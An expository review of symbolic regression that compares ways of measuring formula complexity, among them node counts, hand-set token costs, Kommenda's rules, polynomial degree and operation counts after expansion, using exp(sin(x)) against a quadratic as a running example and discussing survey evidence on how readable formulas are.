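# Penalising complex building blocks in learned formulas: what it does for readability and what it costs in accuracy

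## How formulas are learned from data, and where a preference for simplicity enters

Symbolic regression is a family of machine-learning methods that take a table of measurements and return a formula. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer only adjusts its numbers. In symbolic regression, the computer searches for the form as well. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?* (2026), for instance, searches simultaneously over the operations in an expression, how they are combined and the values of the constants.

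People accept the extra work because they can read the resulting formula. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reviews the field, mentions a scoring equation that researchers derived from health records to predict which patients have treatment-resistant hypertension. A doctor can check such an equation term by term, which is hard to do with a neural network.

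Many of these methods penalise complicated building blocks more than simple ones, so they can choose a polynomial over a combination of sines and exponentials that fits the data slightly better.

### Atoms, trees and error

The data are N pairs, each with an input x and a measured output y. An atom is one building block that a method may use in a formula, such as x, x², sin(x) or 1/x. The list of atoms on offer is the dictionary, and the user normally writes it. (Other names in the literature are library, basis and operator set.)

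A program usually stores a formula as an expression tree, with variables and constants at the leaves and operations at the internal nodes. The tree for exp(sin(x)) is a chain of three nodes, with exp at the top, sin below it and x at the bottom. To evaluate the formula, the program starts at the leaf and works up. A formula's size is the number of nodes in its tree, so exp(sin(x)) has size 3, while 1 + x + x²/2 has size 9 if x² is stored as x times x.

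Fixing the shape still leaves the constants open. In a + bx + cx² the program must find a, b and c, and it does so by making the error on the data as small as it can. The usual error is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

where f(xᵢ) is the formula's prediction for the i-th input. The MSE changes with the units of y, so for comparisons across datasets people tend to report R² instead:

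R² = 1 − Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

with ȳ the average of the measured outputs. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit. At 0 the formula does no better than a constant guess at the average, and a negative value means it does worse than that.

### Adding atoms, or composing them

Sparse regression builds a formula as a weighted sum of atoms from a dictionary. Suppose the dictionary holds 1, x, x², x³, sin(x) and exp(x). The method evaluates all six at every data point and uses ordinary least squares to fit their coefficients to the measured outputs. Then it deletes every atom whose coefficient is below a threshold in absolute value, refits the rest, and repeats until the list stops changing. The best-known version is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which is used to find differential equations, so the output it fits is the rate at which a system changes. *An Introduction to Sparse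 Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) is a tutorial on SINDy.

No sum of those six atoms equals exp(sin(x)), so the user would have to think of exp(sin(x)) beforehand and enter it as an atom. *SINDy-KANs* (2026) describes this as a disadvantage of SINDy, since covering compositions may require a very large dictionary. Its remedy is to combine SINDy with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a neural network whose connections each apply a learned one-variable function.

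Tree search combines atoms freely, so it can nest one nonlinear function inside another without the user planning for it. PySR, a widely used open-source program that Cranmer (2023) presents in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, keeps several populations of candidate trees. It draws a few trees at random, usually picks the best, and alters a copy of it, for example by changing a node or swapping in a branch from another tree. Periodically, it simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants.

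This freedom makes the search enormous. The longest target formula in the AI Feynman benchmark, a test set of physics equations, has 40 nodes when written as a tree. According to *NestyNET. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026), there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to label those nodes without changing the tree's shape. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that solves every case quickly.

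### Two formulas that the data cannot separate

Suppose we compare exp(sin(x)) with 1 + x + x²/2 using measurements that all lie between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. The power series of exp(sin(x)) begins 1 + x + x²/2 − x⁴/8, with no cubic term, so the two formulas first differ at fourth order.

| x | exp(sin(x)) | 1 + x + x²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.619 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.615 | 1.625 |
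| 1 | 2.320 | 2.500 |
| 3 | 1.152 | 8.500 |

Inside the interval, exp(sin(x)) and the quadratic differ by at most about 0.01, with a root-mean-square difference of about 0.003. If exp(sin(x)) had generated the data without noise, the quadratic would still reach an R² of about 0.9999. Outside the interval, exp(sin(x)) keeps oscillating between 0.37 and 2.72, while the quadratic grows without limit.

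Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, compare two candidate equations by their average squared difference over the inputs that the data cover. If that average is zero, no method can tell the equations apart, however many measurements there are. This happens for a planet on a perfectly circular orbit, where an inverse-square pull and a linear spring predict the same motion. If the average is small but positive, the number of measurements needed grows in proportion to the noise variance divided by that average. For the example pair, the average squared difference is about 7 × 10⁻⁶. With a measurement scatter of 0.05, the ratio is roughly 350, so a few dozen points would be of little use for telling them apart.

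In one of their experiments, they simulated a small model of atmospheric circulation and gave SINDy a dictionary without any of the terms in the true equations. In one of the model's regimes, a small repeating cycle, SINDy's equations still reached an R² of 1.00 on held-out data for two of the five trajectories.

Statisticians have long known that, for many datasets, many different models are about equally good. Breiman called this the Rashomon Effect, which Rudin (2025) discusses in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. A program that returns one formula has to choose among these models, and its inductive bias is the preference it applies when the data alone don't determine the choice.

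Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) point out in *Bayesian symbolic regression* that there are exponentially more complex formulas than simple ones, so a method with no explicit preference for simplicity, which treats every formula as equally plausible in advance, in effect favours complex ones.

### The general objective

The common way to build in a preference for simplicity is to add a penalty to the error. Give each atom a complexity weight w, the cost of using that atom once. Then score every candidate formula f by

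score(f) = MSE(f) + λ × (sum of the complexity weights of all atoms in f)

and return the formula with the lowest score. The number λ is the penalty strength, which sets how much total complexity counts against error. For a tree, the sum runs over every node, including constants and plus signs. *DeSyR* (2026) gives the two usual choices for the complexity term: the number of nodes, which is the case where every weight equals 1, or a total of costs that differ from one operator to another. Some programs leave λ out of the final choice and show the user a Pareto front, the formulas for which no other is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and better on one of the two.

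The choice of weights can change which formula counts as simpler. By default, PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting its nodes, regardless of what they contain. This gives exp(sin(x)) a complexity of 3 and the quadratic a complexity of 9, so the default favours the nested formula. To reverse this, a user has to give sin and exp more weight. If each of them has weight w and every other node has weight 1, the nested formula has complexity 2w + 1, and the quadratic is simpler only when w is above 4.

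Suppose w = 6, so the nested formula exp(sin(x)) has a complexity of 13 and the quadratic has 9. On noise-free data from exp(sin(x)), evenly spaced over the interval, the quadratic has an MSE of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ and the nested formula has an MSE of zero. The quadratic then gets the lower score whenever λ is larger than about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. That threshold depends on the units of y, because changing from metres to millimetres multiplies the MSE by a million but doesn't change the complexity term.

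Leaving an atom out of the dictionary amounts to giving it an infinite penalty weight, and some methods rule out whole patterns. *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization* (De França, 2025) describes an earlier representation that allowed only weighted sums of single transformed terms, partly because chained nonlinear functions are harder to interpret. That representation could not express exp(sin(x)) or about half of the Feynman equations, and its successor has a looser form.

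### Two reasons to want a simple formula

Overfitting is the older worry. De França formally defines a formula as overfitting if some other formula has a larger error on the training data but a smaller one over all the cases that could arise. Symbolic regression is especially prone to it because a search that allows arbitrarily complex formulas can always lower the training error. De França reports that on some small datasets, tuning gave an earlier version of the program a perfect training R² of 1 but a test R² below zero. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo tried PySR, with default settings, on data generated from the straight line y = −2.3 + 4.1x plus noise. It found the line when the noise was low but overfitted dramatically when the noise was high.

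That does not mean simpler models generally predict better. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, a study of classifiers, concludes that minimising a model's written complexity does not generally maximise its accuracy, though simplicity will often be a useful bias. The philosopher of science Sterkenburg draws on both sides of the dispute to defend a qualified justification of Occam's razor from statistical learning theory.

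The other reason to prefer simple formulas is readability, which is how well a person can work out a formula's values and behaviour by looking at it. Cranmer observes that scientists often adopt an equation that balances accuracy against simplicity rather than the most accurate one available. Readability would be a reason to prefer simple formulas even if they predicted no better than complicated ones.

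Users of the symbolic regression software PySR give different reasons for keeping formulas simple. *Generalized Parton Distributions from Symbolic Regression* (2025), a particle-physics study, relies on PySR's complexity term to avoid overfitting. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), a nuclear-physics study, restricted PySR to addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers up to the fourth to make the formulas easier to interpret.

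Preventing overfitting and keeping formulas readable can call for different penalties, even opposite ones. A standard defence against overfitting is to penalise each constant that the method fits to the data. The quadratic a + bx + cx² has three such constants and exp(sin(x)) has none, so this penalty favours the nested formula. A penalty for unreadability would presumably favour the quadratic.

More data also reduces the need for a penalty against overfitting, but it doesn't make a formula such as exp(sin(x)) any easier to read. With a million measurements, there is little risk that a formula with three constants is fitting noise, so a penalty against overfitting should count for very little.

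Some complexity measures score the function a formula computes, not the way it is written. Vladislavleva, Smits and den Hertog (2009), in *Order of nonlinearity as a complexity measure*, score a formula by the lowest degree of polynomial that approximates it well, because they want smooth models that extrapolate reliably. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, apply a related idea to neural networks and find that their degree-based score tracks how well a network generalises. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, with a tolerance of 0.01, a measure of this kind gives both example formulas degree two, so it does not distinguish between them. That is the right result for predicting within the interval, but it does not help someone who has to read the formula.

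### The case for the penalty

Overfitting alone therefore does not justify an extra penalty on sines and exponentials. The argument for one is mostly about readability and depends on three premises.

1. *Complexity scores track what makes formulas hard to read.* Often this is true by definition only. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* (2025) reports that researchers typically define the interpretability of an expression as the sum of the complexity scores of its parts, which leaves open whether people find low-scoring formulas easier. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, object that neither size nor the more elaborate scores start from how a person analyses a formula. They single out a scheme that rates e^(sin √x) as nearly 4,000 times more complex than 7x² + 3x + 5, and say it is unclear under what assumptions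 anyone would find that intuitive.

2. *The penalty can be set in a way that is not arbitrary.* Guimerà and Sales-Pardo count three choices in traditional symbolic regression that rest on rules of thumb: the error measure, the complexity measure, and the rule for picking one formula in the end. They would replace all three with a single quantity from probability theory, the description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the formula plus the bits needed to state its errors. De França adds a practical complaint, that results can be very sensitive to the penalty strength and that the best value can differ from one dataset to the next. For Cranmer the weights should depend on the reader. A dilogarithm (a special function common in particle physics) may look commonplace to a particle physicist and very strange to someone who studies fluids, so PySR lets users set their own.

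3. *The accuracy lost is small enough to be worth it.* Rudin's argument gives some grounds for optimism. Where outcomes are noisy, many models perform about equally well, and some of those are likely to be simple. But Rudin expects less of this where there is little noise, as in much of physics, and the simple models in question include decision trees and anything else that fits on an index card, so the argument is not specifically about atoms. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar supply a less comfortable case. They ran PySR on a measured curve of stress against strain for aluminium at 300 °C, which a person can describe in a few words: it rises in a straight line, then bends over and falls. A straight line reached an R² of 0.529 and a single cosine at most 0.770. Every formula they list with an R² above 0.8 has a logarithm or an exponential inside a cosine, and the best of them, at 0.970, has an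 exponential inside a cosine inside another cosine.

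## Ways to measure the complexity of a building block

When Kacprzyk and van der Schaar fitted the aluminium curve, PySR measured complexity by size, the number of nodes in a formula. The straight line 78.8 − 285x has 5 nodes and the cosine 74.9 cos(7.78x) has 6, so by this measure a cosine is barely more complex than a line. The gap is much larger under other measures, and the choice of measure determines which formula a penalty will favour.

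Most measures score a formula as someone has written it down, and one function has many written forms. The quadratic from the example pair could appear as

- 1 + x + x·x/2,
- 1 + x + square(x)/2, if the dictionary has an atom for squaring, or
- (1 + square(1 + x))/2.

All three give the same output for every x, so a score that describes the function should be the same for each, but most measures score them differently.

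### Number of terms

Users of sparse regression methods such as SINDy usually count the terms with nonzero coefficients. The quadratic has three terms: 1, x and x². The nested formula exp(sin(x)) has one, if the user has put it in the dictionary of candidate terms.

In *AutoSINDY*, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) object that this count assigns the same complexity to the single variable x₁ and the degree-four product x₁²x₂x₃. A short list of complicated terms therefore looks as simple as an equally short list of simple ones.

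Counting terms ignores the complexity inside each atom, so the count depends on the dictionary as much as on the function. If (1 + x)² is in the dictionary, the quadratic 1 + x + ½x² can be written as ½ + ½(1 + x)², which has two terms. If the user enters the whole quadratic as an atom, it has one term. Counting terms works well when all the atoms are about equally complex, as in a linear model where each atom is a single variable.

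### Number of nodes, and sums over subtrees

Node count includes the nodes inside each atom. It is 3 for the nested formula and 9 for the quadratic, or 8 if the dictionary has a square atom. Another common measure is depth. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026), a paper on prediction models built from human-readable concepts, defines it as the number of steps from the root of the tree to the furthest leaf. The nested formula has depth 2 and the quadratic has depth 3, so the nested formula is simpler on both measures.

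Benchmarks use node counts too. *FrontierCS* (2025), a set of problems for AI models, includes a symbolic regression task that adds 2 to a formula's complexity for every operator with two inputs, such as +, and 1 for every operator with one input, such as sin. The total is always one less than the node count, because a tree with b two-input operators has b + 1 leaves. On the benchmark's illustrated example, a human expert with symbolic regression tools found a formula of complexity 12, and GPT-5 found one of complexity 19.

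Even the number of nodes can depend on notation. *MOT-SR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes equations as Python code, and the size of the code's syntax tree is used as a stand-in for the size of the formula. This avoids converting every candidate into a mathematical tree. But `np.sin(x)` can have more nodes than an addition, because the syntax tree also records the function call and the library name. The same formula would therefore get a different score in another programming language.

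A more basic problem with adding up nodes is that, if every node has a fixed positive weight, nesting two functions always scores as simpler than adding them. For example, exp(sin(x)) has 3 nodes and exp(x) + sin(x) has 5, because the sum needs a plus sign and a second x. Giving exp and sin a higher weight doesn't help, since both formulas contain each function once.

Another measure adds up the sizes of the subtrees rooted at every node, so nodes deeper in the tree are counted more often. It is called visitation length or expressional complexity. Vladislavleva (2008) uses it in *Model-based Problem Solving through Symbolic Regression via Pareto Genetic Programming* because it favours flat trees over deep ones with the same number of nodes. For example, exp(x) + sin(x) scores 5 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 11, while a chain of four nested functions applied to x, which also has 5 nodes, scores 15.

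The restriction to trees of equal size matters. The nested formula exp(sin(x)) has a sum of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so it still scores lower than exp(x) + sin(x), and much lower than the quadratic, which scores 25. The 25 assumes that the program adds 1 and x first. If it stores the formula as 1 + (x + x·x/2), the tree is deeper and the score rises to 29, although no reader would notice the moved brackets.

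### Costs set by hand

If a sine should cost more than a plus sign, the obvious thing to do is to say so. *Symbolic Quantile Regression for the Interpretable Prediction of Conditional Quantiles* uses this table, following a convention from earlier work:

| Token | Cost |
|---|---|
| +, −, ×, variable, constant | 1 |
| ÷, square | 2 |
| sin, cos | 3 |
| exp, log, square root | 4 |

A formula's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its tokens, which are the nodes of its tree. The nested formula, exp(sin(x)), has complexity 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The quadratic has complexity 10 if it contains a division by 2, or 9 if it contains a multiplication by 0.5. So exp(sin(x)) is the simpler formula even though this table gives exp four times the complexity of a plus sign. The quadratic with a division would be simpler only if the complexities of exp and sin added up to more than 9, and here they add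 up to 7.

The table handles squares fairly well. Squaring has a complexity of 2, so square(x) and x·x both have a complexity of 3. The totals differ for longer arguments because the product repeats the argument. For example, square(1 + x) has a complexity of 5, while (1 + x)·(1 + x) has a complexity of 7.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies*, combine several counts in one score. They search for short formulas that tell a shop or warehouse how much stock to order, and they define complexity as

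nodes + depth + 2 × (fitted parameters) + 1.5 × (nonlinear operators).

Depth here is the number of nodes along the longest path, so a single leaf has depth 1. The nonlinear operators are minimum, maximum, absolute value, clipping to a range, an indicator that is 1 when one quantity exceeds another, and a ratio with a safeguard against division by zero. A rule that orders the smaller of two fitted amounts has 3 nodes, depth 2, 2 parameters and 1 nonlinear operator, so it scores 3 + 2 + 4 + 1.5 = 10.5. The node count measures a rule's length, and the depth measures its nesting. Fitted parameters and nonlinear operators add further to the score because they make a rule harder to tune and structurally more complex.

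Their list of operators has no exp or sin. If both counted as nonlinear, exp(sin(x)) would score 3 + 3 + 0 + 3 = 9, and the quadratic with fixed constants would score 9 + 4 = 13. With three constants to fit, as in a + bx + cx·x, the quadratic would score 11 + 4 + 6 = 21. The parameter penalty mainly reflects the effort of tuning, not how hard the formula is to read, and a single score doesn't show how much of each it contains. Multiplication isn't on the nonlinear list, so x·x gets no extra penalty although it is a nonlinear function of x.

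Chen and colleagues' search keeps a library of useful subexpressions that a formula can refer to by name. Before scoring, they replace every name with the full subexpression, so a formula can't get a lower complexity score by using a name for something long. A square atom could also be called a label for x·x, but they expand formulas only down to the basic operators of their grammar. Every scheme has to stop expanding somewhere, and its designers have to choose the complexity of the functions that remain.

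### Costs that grow with the argument

Kommenda (2018), in *Local Optimization and Complexity Control for Symbolic Regression*, wanted a measure that takes account of what the functions do but is as quick to compute as a node count and doesn't depend on the data. His rules start at the leaves and work up. If a and b are subexpressions with costs A and B, then:

| Expression | Cost |
|---|---|
| constant | 1 |
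| variable | 2 |
| a + b, a − b | A + B |
| a × b, a ÷ b | (A + 1) × (B + 1) |
| square(a) | A² |
| √a | A³ |
| sin(a), cos(a), tan(a) | 2^A |
| exp(a), log(a) | 2^A |

Under Kommenda's rules, a function's complexity depends on its argument. The complexity of sin(x) is only 2² = 4, but that of exp(sin(x)) is 2⁴ = 16. The sum exp(x) + sin(x) has a complexity of only 4 + 4 = 8. The rules therefore penalise nesting, which a sum of fixed complexities per function cannot do. Kommenda intends this to push complicated functions towards the leaves of the tree, where they act on a single variable and the rest of the formula stays readable.

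He also explains why a constant has a complexity of 1 rather than 0. If constants had a complexity of 0, a product containing one could also have a complexity of 0, and the search would fill up with expressions made only of constants. The rule for products adds 1 for the same reason.

Under these rules, the quadratic is simpler than exp(sin(x)), which costs 16, only if the program has a square atom. With that atom, x² costs 2² = 4, dividing by 2 gives (4 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 10, and the whole formula costs 1 + 2 + 10 = 13. Without it, x² is written as x·x, which costs 3 × 3 = 9. Dividing by 2 then gives 10 × 2 = 20, and the whole formula costs 1 + 2 + 20 = 23.

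Changing the units has an even larger effect. If x is an angle recorded in degrees instead of radians, exp(sin(x)) becomes exp(sin(0.01745x)). The product inside has a complexity of 2 × 3 = 6, which raises the complexity of the sine from 4 to 2⁶ = 64 and that of the exponential from 16 to 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. By node count, the same change takes the formula from 3 to 5. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar point out more generally that a change of units lengthens a formula and therefore changes its score in any method that penalises length.

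They also call the exact rules arbitrary, since it is unclear why sin and log should raise the cost so differently from squaring or taking a square root. The ratio they dispute, nearly 4,000 between e^(sin √x) and 7x² + 3x + 5, comes from a 2015 version. In the 2018 thesis, √x costs 2³ = 8, the sine costs 2⁸ = 256, and the whole formula costs 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, against 17 for the polynomial. The 2015 ratio would follow if a square root cost A² instead of A³, where A is the cost of the expression under the root. The formula would then cost 2¹⁶ = 65,536, which is 3,855 times 17. If that is what changed, a different exponent in one rule raised the formula's cost by more than seventy orders of magnitude.

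How bad this is depends on how the method uses the score. If the method multiplies the complexity by λ and adds the result to the error, a value of 10⁷⁷ effectively bans the formula. But Kommenda lets the search build a Pareto front, where only the order of the scores matters. *MOT-SR* also relies on this. Whether e^(sin √x) scores 65,536 or 10⁷⁷, it ranks behind the polynomial. The ratios between scores therefore don't need to be meaningful for this use, but the order has to be right, and the square atom shows that the order can depend on how somebody wrote x².

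### Scoring the function instead of the formula

The order of nonlinearity, the polynomial-degree score from Vladislavleva and colleagues, avoids much of this because it depends on the curve a formula produces. They introduced it after noticing that formulas with low expressional complexity could still behave badly outside the range of the training data, since a shorter formula isn't necessarily smoother.

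The quadratic has degree two on any interval. With a tolerance of 0.01, the nested formula, exp(sin(x)), also needs a polynomial of degree two between −0.5 and 0.5, but it needs degree nine between −3 and 3. This is the clearest evidence from any of these measures that the quadratic is simpler, but it depends on data that cover the wider range.

In principle the degree doesn't depend on how a formula is written, because x·x and square(x) trace the same curve. But the program computes the measure piece by piece, so the result can still depend on the way the formula is written. According to Kommenda's summary of the rules, a constant has order 0, a variable has order 1, a sum takes the larger of its parts' orders, and a product adds them. These rules give (x + 1)·(x + 1) + (−1)·x·x order 2, because both products have order 2. But the squares cancel, leaving 2x + 1, which has order 1. The polynomial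 fits inside the tree also make the measure slower to compute than a node count.

Vanneschi and colleagues proposed another measure of this type in 2010. For each input, it sorts the data by that input and counts how often the formula's output switches between rising and falling, then averages the counts over the inputs. Between −0.5 and 0.5 both example formulas only rise, so both score 0. Between −3 and 3 the quadratic turns once and exp(sin(x)) turns twice. Kommenda points out that the count depends heavily on which data points are available. For example, a sine sampled only at multiples of π looks flat and scores 0.

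Kacprzyk and van der Schaar accept that nonlinearity may matter for generalisation and that curvature may be a good way to detect overfitting. They object, as with the other scores, that neither is clearly connected to how a person understands a formula. The example pair supports them, because someone who wants the value at x = 0.3 can work out the quadratic by hand but will probably need a calculator for exp(sin(x)).

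### Counting operations after expansion

Basiri and Nicholson first put every formula into the same form by multiplying out all brackets with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. They then count every addition, multiplication, power, sine and other operation.

They needed this because the methods they compare write their results differently. One test case is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of a self-sustaining oscillation, whose second equation contains the term μ(1 − x₀²)x₁. PySR tends to return this factored form, while SINDy always returns the expanded form μx₁ − μx₀²x₁. The factored system has 5 operations and the expanded one has 6, so counting operations in the formulas as written would favour PySR even though the two forms are mathematically equivalent.

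SymPy counts a leading minus sign as an operation, so −2x₀ − 3x₁ would count as more complex than 2x₀ + 3x₁. To avoid this, they flip the sign of the whole expression before counting if the first term is negative.

The count is still somewhat uneven because SINDy writes a fitted coefficient in front of every term, even where the true coefficient is 1. A SINDy model with exactly the right terms for the Van der Pol oscillator therefore has 8 operations, while the true equations have 6.

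Counting operations identifies bloated models. Basiri and Nicholson tested five methods on six simulated systems at eight noise levels, running each method 20 times per system and noise level. On the Van der Pol oscillator, SINDy with a large general-purpose dictionary returned equations with a median of 274 operations, compared with 8 for their own method, AutoSINDy.

AutoSINDy also uses the operation count to choose which atoms enter its dictionary. It runs PySR on small random subsets of the data and splits every formula on the resulting Pareto fronts into its terms. It then goes through the terms from fewest operations to most, accepting a term only if its values on the data aren't too strongly correlated with those of any term already accepted. For example, exp(sin(x)) has a correlation of about 0.99 with x on inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. If both were candidates, x would come first,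 and any threshold below 0.99 would exclude exp(sin(x)). A version of SINDy that is less sensitive to noise then picks the final terms from the dictionary.

AutoSINDy's equations predicted a new, noise-free trajectory with an R² above 0.99 in 89.7% of runs, compared with 45.0% for ordinary SINDy with the large dictionary and 22.3% for PySR on its own. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but weak evidence for the rule of taking simple terms first, because the methods differ in several other ways.

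Basiri and Nicholson limited the formulas that PySR may propose to 8, 12 or 16 nodes and measured how well the final equations matched the true terms, on a scale where 1 means exactly the true terms. Without noise, the score rose slightly as the limit increased, from 0.88 to 0.89 to 0.90. With 5% noise, it fell from 0.81 at 8 nodes to 0.70 at both 12 and 16.

### What a standard form fixes

Here are the scores of the example pair, with the quadratic written in its three forms. The first row assumes that exp(sin(x)) and (1 + x)² are atoms in the dictionary.

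| Measure | exp(sin(x)) | 1 + x + x·x/2 | 1 + x + square(x)/2 | (1 + square(1 + x))/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Nodes | 3 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Sum of subtree sizes | 6 | 25 | 21 | 25 |
| Token costs set by hand | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Kommenda's rules | 16 | 23 | 13 | 22 |
| Polynomial degree, −0.5 to 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Polynomial degree, −3 to 3 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operations after expansion | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

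Expansion removes the differences between the three forms of the quadratic. This works for any polynomial, because a polynomial has only one expanded form once like terms are collected, and it makes comparisons between methods fairer. *SymbolicArena* (2026), a benchmark for symbolic regression, similarly applies the same simplification procedure to the method's formula and the true one before comparing their node counts.

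However, a standard form can be a bad choice. The formula (1 + x)¹⁰ has two operations, but multiplied out it has eleven terms and 28 operations, and hardly anyone would find that easier to read. When AutoSINDy builds its dictionary, by default it keeps an expression such as (x₀ + x₁)² as one atom instead of expanding it, because this works best when the true equations contain grouped terms.

Expansion also misses many equalities between expressions that are not polynomials. One of the AutoSINDy test systems contains the term γx₁ sin(x₀ + x₂), and its equations have 15 operations in total. SymPy's ordinary expansion does not change the sine. If a method returned the sine as sin(x₀)cos(x₂) + cos(x₀)sin(x₂) instead, the count after expansion would be 22.

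Adding more identities to the procedure helps, but no list of them can be complete. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether two formulas built from x, certain constants, sines, exponentials and absolute values are equal. The least complex formula for a function would be a natural standard form, but for the same reason, no program can reliably find it for every function.

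Partial tests of equivalence often suffice in practice. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) describes a test from earlier work that treats two formulas as equivalent if SymPy can reduce either their difference or their ratio to a constant. The 2025 paper itself argues that any concise equivalent should count as a success, since many formulas have potentially infinitely many equivalents of about the same complexity. An equivalence test can show whether a search has found the right function, but it doesn't give a complexity score.

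A standard form can also make a formula harder to read. People read the version the program prints, and a factored formula may show at a glance where the output is zero, which is harder to see in the expanded version. A score should ignore such differences when it is used to compare two methods, but should probably count them when it is used to measure readability.

A standard form also doesn't settle how complex a sine should be relative to a square. After expansion, exp(sin(x)) has two operations and the quadratic has four, so the nested formula still counts as simpler, as it does under node counting. In the table, the quadratic is rated simpler only under Kommenda's rules with a square atom and under the polynomial degree on the wide interval. A penalty based on any of the other measures would not favour the quadratic over exp(sin(x)) unless the user raised the complexity weights of exp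 and sin by hand.

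## Whether formulas made of simple functions are easier to read

Raising the complexity weights of exp and sin makes sense only if people find those functions harder to read than squares and products. Most researchers take this for granted. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) reviews how the field uses the word "interpretability" and reports that most researchers equate it with sparsity, usually without defining it explicitly. A few groups have tested formulas on people, but they used different tasks and got different results.

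### A quiz with right and wrong answers

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) describes an online quiz that measured two abilities. Simulatability is whether a person can work out a formula's output from its inputs within a reasonable time and margin of error. Decomposability is whether a person can make sense of a formula part by part. The quiz tested this by asking how a formula behaves when one variable changes and the others stay fixed.

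A program generated 1,000 random formulas for the quiz. They could contain up to four variables, some constants (whole numbers from 0 to 10, and 3.14 or 6.28) and eight operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. One simulatability question asks for the value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, with −410, −41, 410 and −20.5 as the possible answers. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. Other simulatability questions ask which graph matches a formula. One decomposability question asks whether 5√sin(x − 3.14) is bounded, and whether it is always defined, as x goes from −1 to 1. It is bounded but not always defined, because for positive x the sine is negative and has no real square root.

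Each respondent answered eight randomly chosen questions, four of each kind, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Every question had four options. The researchers emailed research groups and departments at their own institutions and posted the link on Reddit and Twitter. In about 35 days they collected 2,672 answers from 334 people.

To turn the answers into a score, they described every formula by four counts:

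- its size;
- its number of operations;
- its number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and roots;
- its number of consecutive nestings, where one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another.

They pooled the answers for all formulas with the same four counts and dropped every pool with fewer than 10 answers, which left 73. For each pool they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their reasoning was that people who are unsure of an answer don't feel that they have interpreted the formula correctly. A linear fit to the 73 results, as percentages, gave

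score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive nestings

where a higher score means an easier formula. Here is the example pair, together with the sum of the same two nonlinear functions:

| Formula | Size | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Nestings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(sin(x)) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |
| exp(x) + sin(x) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 69.8 |
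| 1 + x + x·x/2 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 75.3 |

The quadratic is three times as long as exp(sin(x)) but scores 9.1 points higher. A plus sign lowers the score by 0.7, because it counts as both a node and an operation. A sine lowers it by 4.1, about six times as much, compared with three times in the hand-set table of penalties described earlier. Nesting the sine directly inside another such function lowers the score by a further 4.5. At these rates, a polynomial needs 15 arithmetic operations, and 31 nodes in all, before it scores below exp(sin(x)).

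This is the best evidence for the first premise, because it tested whether respondents answered correctly. But when Virgolin and colleagues left out one pool at a time and predicted it from the other 72, the R² was about 0.55 and the mean absolute error was 26%. That error is much larger than the 9.1-point gap between the example formulas, so the score is useful for comparing formulas on average but of little use for comparing any particular pair.

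The survey also had no exponentials such as exp(x), so the score of 66.2 for exp(sin(x)) relies on the assumption that people find exp about as hard as the operations in the quiz. The fit treats all non-arithmetic operations alike, so it supports penalising them more as a group but can't show whether a sine should have a larger penalty than a square root. If a power counts as non-arithmetic, writing x² instead of x·x lowers the quadratic's score from 75.3 to 71.9, though hardly anyone would find x² harder to read.

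Some of the gap may also come from the questions. "Is it always defined?" is easier to answer for a polynomial, which is defined everywhere, than for a square root. That difference is real, but it matters only to readers who need to know where a formula is defined. The researchers also didn't separate experts from beginners, because they had too few respondents and expertise was unevenly spread among them.

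### Searching with the survey score

Virgolin and colleagues then ran two versions of an evolutionary search that looks for a Pareto front. One version minimised error and the points a formula loses under the survey score, while the other minimised error and the number of nodes. Both could use the four arithmetic operations, sin, cos, exp and log, in trees of up to 100 nodes. They compared the versions on 13 datasets, five synthetic and eight real, with between 20 and 10,000 rows. For each dataset they did 50 runs, each with a new random split into training, validation and test data.

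They compared formulas at the same relative position along the two fronts. The version with the survey score had a significantly lower test error on nine datasets close to the accurate end, and on seven a quarter of the way along.

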